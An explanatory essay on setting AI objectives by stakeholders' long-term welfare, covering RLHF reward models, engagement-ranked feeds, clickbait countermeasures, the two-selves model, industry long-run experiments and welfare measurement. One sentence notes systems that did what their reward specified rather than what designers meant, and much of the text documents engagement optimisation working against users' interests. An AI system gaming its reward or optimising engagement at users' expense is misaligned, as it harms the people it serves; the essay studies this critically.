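# Setting AI objectives by what stakeholders value in the long term

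## What a learning system's objective is and who chooses it

A learning system is a computer program that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Its builders have to use a number to tell the training procedure which behaviour is better. This number, which they train or select the system to increase, is its objective. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes the "objective function" as a piece of code that defines how good a hypothetical output would be.

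Designers usually pick a quantity that is easy to record, often an immediate metric, which is one available within seconds or days of the system's action, such as a click or a rating. The alternative is to define the objective by how the affected people fare over months or years in their health, learning, and satisfaction with their lives. That outcome can't be measured when the system acts, and parts of it may never be observable, so any working version needs a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Clicks are proxies too, but the alternative requires designers to specify what the proxy is supposed to stand for and to test whether it does.

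Stakeholders, the people a system affects, need not be its users. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving directions, which can cause congestion in a quiet neighbourhood whose residents may not use the app.

Three systems serve as examples throughout. A social media feed decides which posts a user sees and in what order. X (formerly Twitter) released its feed's code in January 2026, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the code ranks posts by the predicted probability that the user will engage with them. A hospital risk score is a decision-support system, which makes predictions to inform a human's decision. It estimates from a patient's records how much care the patient needs, and physicians use the estimate to decide whom to enrol in a programme of extra support. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes replies to whatever a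 user types. It runs on a language model, a program that its developers first trained to continue text and then trained further, partly on people's judgements of its replies.

### How an objective enters a system

Designers set a predictive model's objective by choosing its target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Training lowers the model's error in predicting that variable, so a risk score becomes accurate about whatever quantity the designers chose. The data include the cost of past care but have no column for healthcare need, so a team may predict cost instead. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), this substitution has added to racial disparities in who receives care.

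In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target variable. Measurement theory in the social sciences assumes that an analyst first defines the concept, then designs a test for it, then collects the data. The interviewees mostly started with existing data and looked for a variable that seemed close enough to the concept. They weighed validity (whether the variable captures the concept) against simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings and the resources required. When a candidate failed on one of these criteria, they might swap it for another. A target variable can therefore be chosen partly because a model predicts it well, which is no evidence that it tracks what anyone wanted. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they do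 show how it happens without anyone being careless.

The choice of what a model should predict is made before training begins, and it can affect how fair the model is. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that if developers treat arrests as a reliable measure of crime, their model will replicate the bias in the arrest records. They also note that an employer may be able to choose among several target variables that serve the business equally well but disadvantage a protected group to different degrees.

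Reinforcement learning works differently. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that the total reward rises. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that this number most often comes from a function that a human has programmed explicitly. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the one following it, and γ (the discount factor) is between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one if γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much if γ = 0.99. The designer who sets γ therefore chooses the horizon, which is how far into the future the objective counts consequences. But a longer horizon doesn't change what the reward measures. If the reward is one point per click, a feed with γ close to 1 will optimize for clicks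 over a year instead of clicks today.

Nobody has managed to write down by hand a function that returns the quality of a chatbot's reply, and so developers estimate one from human ratings. The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a query with two candidate answers and choose the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a score r such that

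P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores imply an even split between the two answers. A one-point gap implies that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, so that its scores predict the recorded choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

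The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". The description is fair because the reward model approximates the annotators' choices, and those choices stand in for how useful an answer will turn out to be to the person who asked. The textbook also stresses that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly use the result of the check as the reward. This removes the annotator, but it works only where correctness is all that matters.

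An objective can also enter after training, when a company decides which product changes to keep. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product and compares the results. Many companies judge the results by a single launch metric, called the "overall evaluation criterion". *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects industry knowledge about this practice from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. Participants described the measured effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision. Even so, a company that repeats this selection thousands of times will move its product towards the launch metric, even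 if no engineer writes that metric into the training code.

### Clickbait and the three steps of current practice

Designers who become unhappy with an objective usually modify it rather than replace it outright. Stray and colleagues examined how companies had modified large recommender systems (the systems that select and rank content in feeds, shops and streaming services) and found a common sequence of steps. Designers identify a concept associated with a bad or good outcome, find a way for a computer to measure it, and adjust the system to make the concept less or more common.

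Clickbait is one of the earliest cases. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely the user was to click on them, which rewarded publishers for headlines that withheld the point of the story. El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced Facebook's response in *News Feed FYI*. For the identification step, they defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. In an initial survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

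Facebook twice defined the concept in measurable terms. Its 2014 version used two signals from user behaviour. The first was whether people who clicked a link spent time reading or came straight back to Facebook. The second was the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares. Facebook reasoned that a link many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed them.

Publishers went on using such headlines. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes the second version, which began by asking whether a headline withholds information needed to understand what the article is about and whether it exaggerates in a way that misleads the reader. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", for example, exaggerates in this way. A team at Facebook applied these criteria to thousands of headlines and checked one another's work. A program then learned from these headlines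 which phrases are common in clickbait and absent from other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Stray and colleagues consider such learned classifiers more effective than hand-designed metrics, and attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

A company can adjust for clickbait at several points. Engineers can add a term for its prevalence to the training objective. Managers can track it in A/B tests and favour changes that reduce it. The company can also remove or demote individual items when it serves the feed. Facebook's 2016 change was largely of this last kind, since links from pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait appeared lower in the feed.

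Users complained and answered a survey, but Facebook's employees wrote the definition, labelled the headlines and decided on the penalty. Stray and colleagues object that this procedure is reactive and takes months if not years for each concept. They add that it favours the designers' own moral views and the problems that designers and their social circles happen to notice. Fixing one problem may also create another that is harder to quantify. A company that stops optimising for clicks and starts optimising for time in the app, for example, may have less clickbait and more addiction. Time spent reading after a click is also an immediate metric, so Facebook replaced a poor short-term signal with a better one that still didn't capture the longer-term effects on its users.

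### Horizon and authority

Critics of engagement metrics tend to complain both that the metrics are short-term and that companies impose them. These complaints are separate, because lengthening an objective's time horizon does not change who chooses it. A designer, an outside expert or the people affected may choose the objective.

Recommender systems provide the clearest evidence. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), when platforms turned to "long-term value", they mostly measured it by retention or sustained engagement, which they treated as proxies for satisfaction. The standard problem, as Sigerson and colleagues describe it, is to predict from seven days of clicks, comments and return visits how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily active users six months later. Six months is a long horizon by industry standards, but the platform chose the target, and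 a person who still opens an app every day after six months may be well served by it or unable to stop.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes the time span over which an objective counts consequences from the range of people whose welfare and agency it includes. According to the paper, engagement objectives are too narrow in both respects because they omit users' long-term cognitive health and the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation. Including everyone's welfare in an objective does not necessarily give everyone a say in choosing it, since a panel of experts could design such an objective without consulting anyone else.

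Stakeholders themselves can set very short-term targets. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced a tool on Threads, the company's text-based social network. Users write a public post asking for more or less of a subject, and the feed adjusts for three days. The best example of a longer-term target set by the person concerned is a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A user would give a system the goal "improve my fitness", and the system would compute its reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

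| | Designers or experts set the target | The people affected set the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | X ranks posts by predicted engagement (PPC Land) | A Threads user asks for more posts about basketball for three days (Meta) |
| **Long horizon** | A platform aims at daily active users six months ahead (Sigerson and colleagues) | A user asks a system to improve their fitness (a proposal, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*) |

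Real cases don't fit these categories neatly, because authority comes in degrees. The user in the fitness example names the goal, while the reward function determines how sleep and steps combine into a score. According to Partnership on AI's reconstruction, when Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed users about which content they found meaningful and trained a predictive model on the answers, but did not consult them on whether this was the right thing to measure. Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers are in much the same position. They supply the judgements, but someone else has decided that the system should learn from judgements on single answers. Supplying data for an objective gives people less influence than choosing it, and a company can collect a great deal of data from people without giving them any say in the objective.

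### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of building objectives around long-term welfare came from several fields and has no single founding text. Medicine and economics contributed methods for judging a treatment or policy by early measurements when the outcome of interest is years away. Measurement theory contributed ways to check whether a number captures the concept it is named after. Research on reward design contributed many examples of systems that did what their reward specified and not what their designers meant. Work on recommender systems came closest to turning these ideas into an explicit proposal.

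Much of that work passed through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of roughly 100 companies, universities, media and civil society organisations. Its 2020 work on metrics, "What Are You Optimizing For?", set out to document the measures that AI designers were using and to make human-centred ones standard practice. Partnership on AI sketches a procedure that starts from a measure of well-being, whereas current practice usually starts from a problem someone has noticed. A team first selects the measure, and the involvement of affected people matters most at this stage. The team then defines a proxy that it can calculate from data on only the people the system affects, and that it can estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced. The proxy becomes a performance measure for the team, which may write it into the system's objective or improve it by changing the product in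 some other way. Because conditions change and any target is liable to be gamed, the team must keep re-evaluating the measure.

The same text concedes that no one knows quite how a platform would ask a billion people what to optimise for. It argues for trying because large-scale optimisation is already under way, so declining to choose a better metric leaves the existing one in place. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds that a designer who wants only to prevent harm must still specify some positive objective, since a rule against false information does not determine which true stories a news recommender should show. The paper lists optimisation for long-term outcomes among the open problems.

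*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) extends the proposal from feeds to chatbots. It proposes that developers treat longer-term outcomes as primary targets in training and evaluation, instead of assuming that momentary satisfaction predicts them. Users would choose the chatbot's role, such as concierge, collaborator or coach, and could opt into a mode that puts longer-term outcomes ahead of momentary comfort.

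## Why immediate metrics can miss what people value

Proposals to train feeds or chatbots on longer-term outcomes assume that momentary satisfaction is an unreliable guide to how people fare. The argument for that assumption has three premises:

1. Optimisation raises whatever quantity the designers measure.
2. Immediate metrics record impulses, first impressions or a designer's belief about what helps people.
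3. What these metrics record can diverge from what people value.

If the premises hold, a company that gets better at optimising may leave people worse off, even if everyone involved means well and the software works as intended.

Optimisation raises the measured quantity, but how much this matters depends on how capable the system is. Harry Shum, a Microsoft vice president, made this point about the search engine Bing in his introduction to a blog post by Craswell and Radlinski, *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He wrote that Bing has no perfect measure of user satisfaction and relies on proxies, and that the choice of proxy strongly influences the results once the learning systems are powerful enough.

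A more common objection is that companies don't optimise for engagement alone. Writers who have worked in and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that a company that wants its platform to last must think more broadly about the platform's health. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop of 18 people from platforms and universities, partly supports this objection. According to the paper, the core of a typical ranking algorithm is a weighted sum of predicted engagements, such as the probabilities of a click and a like, but the algorithm often has hundreds of further terms, and most platforms give substantial weight to an item's quality. Most large platforms still rank primarily by predicted engagement, so the argument that immediate metrics can miss what people value largely applies to them.

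Watch time can reflect impulse. Stray and colleagues note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. A rating of a chatbot's answer records a first impression if the annotator gives it before anyone has acted on the advice. Quality scores reflect a designer's beliefs, because the platform gives an item the same score for every viewer. Surveys can also reflect a designer's beliefs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

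An impulsive click can lead to something worthwhile, so none of this establishes that the metrics diverge from what people value. It is harder to determine when and how often the two diverge.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how immediate metrics can miss what users value even when a platform's only aim is to make them happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The host has assumed that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference.

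In the model, a user views items one at a time, and two selves share control. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For every item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

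A session therefore has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user stays only as long as impulse keeps winning, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

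If the net value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten items and gains 1 from each. The platform now makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Chance that impulse takes the next item (p) | Average items per session | Average net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
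| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions nearly double while the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. They are longest, at 20 items, when p is about 0.91, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where the visit is worth nothing. Beyond that point the user quits abruptly, which would puzzle a platform that had seen engagement rise with every previous change.

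Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and instead finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95. Sessions again reach 20 items, but this time the net value is 20. A platform that observes only session length can't distinguish this improvement from the deterioration in the table.

Moreishness isn't always bad, either, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If each item's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, the user is best off when p is about 0.68. Sessions then average 12 items and are worth 14.7, compared with 10 when p is 0. Up to that point, raising engagement also benefits the user. But a platform that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.95, where sessions average almost 30 items and are again worth nothing.

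Engagement and value can also differ when users don't act on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep a viewer watching when one short video would have served them better. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones, an assumption that could be wrong for someone who is too strict with themselves. The model's users also forecast correctly and can stay away, so a visit is never worse for them on average than no visit, only worse than the visit the platform could have offered. Real users may forecast badly, and then a visit could leave them worse off than staying away.

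A platform could measure how moreish its content is by asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, this gap is p/(1 − p) items. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the gap the new target, because someone who never opens the app has no regretted use.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement diverged from what users valued on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts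 that the person followed. They used this chronological timeline as a baseline because a feed might be full of angry tweets only because the person follows angry people.

Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers varied within the chronological timeline. Overall, participants rated the tweets selected by the ranking 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, a slight difference, but they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though participants in this study said they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

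The political tweets that the ranking chose were 0.75 SD angrier than the baseline. They also expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about those opponents after reading them.

This is good evidence that engagement diverges from what people say they prefer for one kind of content. People mildly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so it doesn't show that engagement is a worthless signal. The sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Participants also judged each tweet within minutes of the feed's collection, so their stated preferences, though more considered than clicks, are still an immediate metric.

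Giving people what they asked for did not remove every problem either. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement timeline, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

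A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with people's broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition or personal achievement, each post expressed. They then correlated each user's own ranking of the values with the values in the posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

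Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but Republicans' replies barely favoured such posts and Democrats' replies slightly favoured posts that didn't fit, probably because people reply to argue. Code that Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the data on participants' own engagement come from only 149 people. People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. For example, someone who cares a great deal about nature may not want a feed full of posts on conservation.

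If the explanation is right, the effort someone puts into a response is a poor sign of whether they value what prompted it. But Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants found, from industry experience, that high-effort responses, such as longer comments, tend to be more useful for keeping users over the long term. A signal can therefore be good at predicting whether people will come back but poor at showing what they care about.

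### Short-run and long-run effects in industry experiments

Companies can check whether immediate metrics often mislead by running experiments longer, to see whether changes that raise engagement in the first week lower it later as disappointed users leave. According to Sigerson and colleagues, most participants in the industry workshop on long-term evaluation did not see opposite short-run and long-run effects as a common problem. Google has found that short-run effects usually have the same direction as long-run ones, and Netflix has reported similar agreement between early and later launch decisions. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

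The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. At Pinterest, an experiment with badges initially raised daily active users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. A one-week test of such a change may get the direction right but badly underestimate the size of the effect.

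Participants said reversals are more common in three situations. The first is aggressive monetisation in games, which brings in revenue at first and then drives players away. The second is pricing experiments at businesses such as Airbnb, where an early count can mislead because guests book at different times before a stay. The third is changes to the quality or relevance of content.

Ranking by predicted engagement may favor lower-quality posts. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality, especially posts about politics or health. In an internal Facebook analysis, users called posts with very high reach "bad for the world" more often than the average post. But the relationship is hard to measure. A post with a low quality score gets into a feed only if its predicted engagement is high, so among displayed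 posts the two will look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated across all posts. Some evidence also appears to point the other way. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. However, the ordinary feeds already included quality filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

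Facebook tested the filters by switching many of them off for a random group of users. The filters against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After one month, the group was more active by most measures than users who kept the filters, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book, and they don't say how large the later decline was.

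YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A typical two- or three-week test would have shown only the loss.

Bing ran the most thoroughly documented of these experiments. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports that the company enrolled 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011 and gave about half of them an older, worse ranking algorithm. These users rephrased searches that had failed, so on the first day they made over 2% more queries per session than the others, and the increase stayed at around 1% for the first two weeks. Their visits also appeared to rise for three days, though the rise wasn't statistically significant, and then fell. The fall took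 almost two weeks to become significant.

Across all users, active days fell by only about a third of 1%, because most people rarely look beyond the top few results, which often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore also followed about 5,000 users who first met a badly degraded search after the third week. Within days, these users made about 5% fewer daily visits than a similar group with the normal ranking, and up to 20% fewer at the worst point. They also turned to easier searches, such as the name of a website they already knew. An engineer who judged success by queries per session would have launched the worse algorithm.

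It is hard to say how representative either the reversals or the agreements are. Workshop participants thought that the public literature overstates reversals because they make better stories. The experiments that show agreement are also a selected group, because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large in either direction and reserve long tests for changes they consider important. Short tests also overrepresent highly active users and can miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test, including people who might have come back to a better product. Microsoft's test for a reversal can miss effects that turn slightly negative, since these are often too small to reach significance. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

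Reversals may be rare across all of a platform's experiments but still common among those that raise clicks by lowering the quality of what people see. Many experiments have nothing to do with quality, so their stable results are weak evidence about such changes. The rarity of reversals is a reason to trust a one-week result for most product changes, but only a weak reason to trust it for a ranking change that lowers quality to gain clicks.

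The long-run outcomes in all of these experiments were also business metrics, such as visits and watch time, and retention does not measure welfare. In the two-selves example, the user keeps opening the app while the value of a visit falls from 10 to 1, and a company that tracked visits would see no reversal until the user quit. When results at one week and six months agree, the early metric may track what people value, or both metrics may miss it in the same way.

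Experiments that ask about well-being directly have been inconclusive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. They caution that this does not prove feeds have no effect on well-being, partly because publishers adapt what they produce to the ranking, and experiments that compare individual users cannot capture this adaptation.

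## What welfare is and how it can be measured

A company can't measure whether its feed leaves people better off without some view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers call this welfare or well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, which may differ from what is morally good or good for other people. Health is part of well-being, but probably not all of it.

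### One life under three accounts

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes theories based on happiness, on fulfilled desires and on a list of goods. How well someone's life is going can depend on which theory we use. For example, a woman might open a video feed every evening and watch for two hours. Whenever a clip ends, she wants another, and she finds most of them mildly pleasant. The next morning she regrets the evening, and when she thinks about her life as a whole, she wishes she spent her evenings reading or seeing friends. She has done this for three years, and any measure of retention would place her among the platform's most loyal users.

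According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If someone enjoys an evening and later regrets how she spent it, the enjoyment adds to her welfare, and the regret reduces it only to the extent that it feels bad. Two mildly pleasant hours followed by ten unpleasant minutes could therefore be better for her than a dull evening with a book. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while they were plugged in. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in, which suggests that welfare includes more than how life feels from the inside. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism because of this example alone.

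Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Economists came to favour them because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, whereas choices seem to reveal preferences. Whether the feed makes the woman better off depends on which of her desires count. A "summative" theory counts all of them, adding the strength of each fulfilled desire and subtracting the strength of each unfulfilled one. Suppose the feed fulfils a desire of strength 2 on 300 evenings a year, while her standing wish to live differently, which has a strength of 100, goes unfulfilled. The total is 600 − 100 = 500, so on this theory the feed has improved her life.

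Parfit rejects this way of counting with an example about addiction. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have a free supply for life, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would prefer not to be addicted, but that preference is weaker than the sum of the morning desires, so a summative theory implies that the person who addicted you benefited you. Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because a person in agony would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. On that view, only the woman's unfulfilled wish counts, not her 300 evening desires.

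Regret is an incomplete guide to global preferences because, as Parfit argues, we must also consider the preferences a person would have had if they had lived differently. Someone may be mildly glad they chose their life but would have been much gladder had they chosen another. Similarly, a monk who grew up in a monastery may turn down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they were fully informed. A teenager who has never spent an evening without a social media feed may also not know what the alternative would be like.

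Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and he counts being deceived or manipulated among the bad things. The woman's score depends on what the feed displaces. If she has lost friendships because of it, her life is worse, even if she enjoyed every evening and regretted none. Critics call such theories elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them.

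A company could try to avoid choosing among these theories. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a scorecard of capabilities, such as bodily health and freedom of affiliation, that people with different views of the good life could accept. This makes agreement easier, but somebody still has to decide whose capabilities to count and how much weight to give each one.

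### Why retention is not yet a welfare measure

Retention measures whether users come back. Because it counts choices, it comes closest to measuring welfare as the summative desire theory defines it, but it omits unfulfilled desires and the strength of each desire. A hedonist would also need to know how the visits felt. Someone who counts global preferences would ask whether the user wants this habit in her life, and an objective list theorist would ask what she has given up for it.

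The woman in the example may have the same record of daily visits as a man who uses the platform to talk to his family abroad, and a company can't tell them apart by tracking their visits for longer. Retention could still be a useful proxy for welfare, since people leave services they find worthless. But a company can find out how useful it is only by comparing it with a more credible measure of welfare.

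### Instruments for measuring welfare

Psychologists who study happiness usually rely on what people report about themselves. A life-satisfaction question asks people how satisfied they are with their life overall, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Because it covers life as a whole, it fits a global desire theory better than it fits hedonism. The woman might answer 6, taking into account her job and her marriage as well as her evenings. This breadth helps to detect harms that nobody thought to ask about, but it also means that a single product will rarely change the answer much. People who don't know what they are missing, like the monk, may report high satisfaction.

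Momentary reports come closer to what a hedonist would want to measure. Researchers prompt people at intervals, often by phone, to say how they feel at that moment, then average the answers. The woman would probably report feeling fairly good at ten in the evening and worse at seven in the morning. This method relies less on memory than asking about the past does, but it captures her wish for a different life only if that wish affects her mood. The prompts also interrupt people, who may ignore them when most absorbed in something.

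Neither instrument covers everything on a typical objective list. The psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed that his field study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment instead of happiness alone.

A platform can also ask a narrower question afterward, such as whether a post or a session was worth the user's time. The answer concerns something the platform chose to show, so engineers can act on it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), some platforms survey users to identify long-term value but typically reach only a small share of them. The institute considers it reasonable to predict everyone else's answers from these responses, because the prediction still rests on information that users gave explicitly. Prediction adds its own errors, though, and a user's ratings of single items may not reflect how they value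 the whole session. The woman could rate each of 200 clips as worth thirty seconds and still think the evening was wasted.

Objective outcomes, such as hours of sleep, exam results or readmissions to hospital, don't depend on anyone's self-assessment. Health economists have gone furthest in combining such outcomes into one number. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) multiplies the length of life by its quality, where 0 means death and 1 means perfect health, so ten years at a quality of 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. Jenkins and Nericcio think this works reasonably well in medicine, where the aim is fairly clear, but they see no obvious equivalent of the health score for a system that recommends prison sentences. They also object that QALYs ignore how benefits are distributed.

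They worry more broadly about "measurability bias", the tendency to choose outcomes that are easy to count. For example, a social network's active users are easier to count than the isolation it may cause. They cite research in which people living in severe poverty spoke more of powerlessness, shame and humiliation than of physical pain or material discomfort. A measure based only on income and disease would have left out what those people considered most important.

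IEEE (2020), a professional association of engineers, publishes recommended practice 7010 for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an introduction by members of the group that wrote the standard, describes it as the first industry standard on the subject that they know of. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes the assessment as iterative. Developers work out which parts of life their system might affect, then consult users and people affected indirectly, and collect data. The standard covers twelve domains, including health, work, community, education, government and the environment, which makes developers more likely to notice effects outside their product's purpose, such as air pollution. To turn these domains into an objective, developers must still decide how much health is worth how much education.

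### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a method from the social sciences to judge such instruments. They call something a "construct" if nobody can observe it directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and every such inference involves assumptions. Welfare is a construct, and people disagree about how to define it as well as how to measure it. When a construct is contested in this way, Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of it they are trying to measure.

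A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. One test is to measure the same thing twice. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Such failures can also come from a badly chosen time window. Britain's Universal Credit system measured income over a rolling month, so it could count salaries paid on 30 March and 29 April as one month's income and cut the claimant's benefit. But results may also differ because the thing being measured has changed. Mood should vary from hour to hour, so reports of momentary mood that never varied would be suspicious.

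A reliable measure can still have low construct validity, meaning that it poorly captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to retention as a measure of welfare.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Retention as a measure of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Partly, since people tend to leave services they dislike |
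| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out regret and includes habit |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A company could compare it with life satisfaction |
| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct instead? | It may track how hard the product is to put down |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that it doesn't include? | A company could check it against sleep or health |
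| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Losing a job usually makes life worse but may lead to more visits |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | A company that maximises it may make the product harder to put down |

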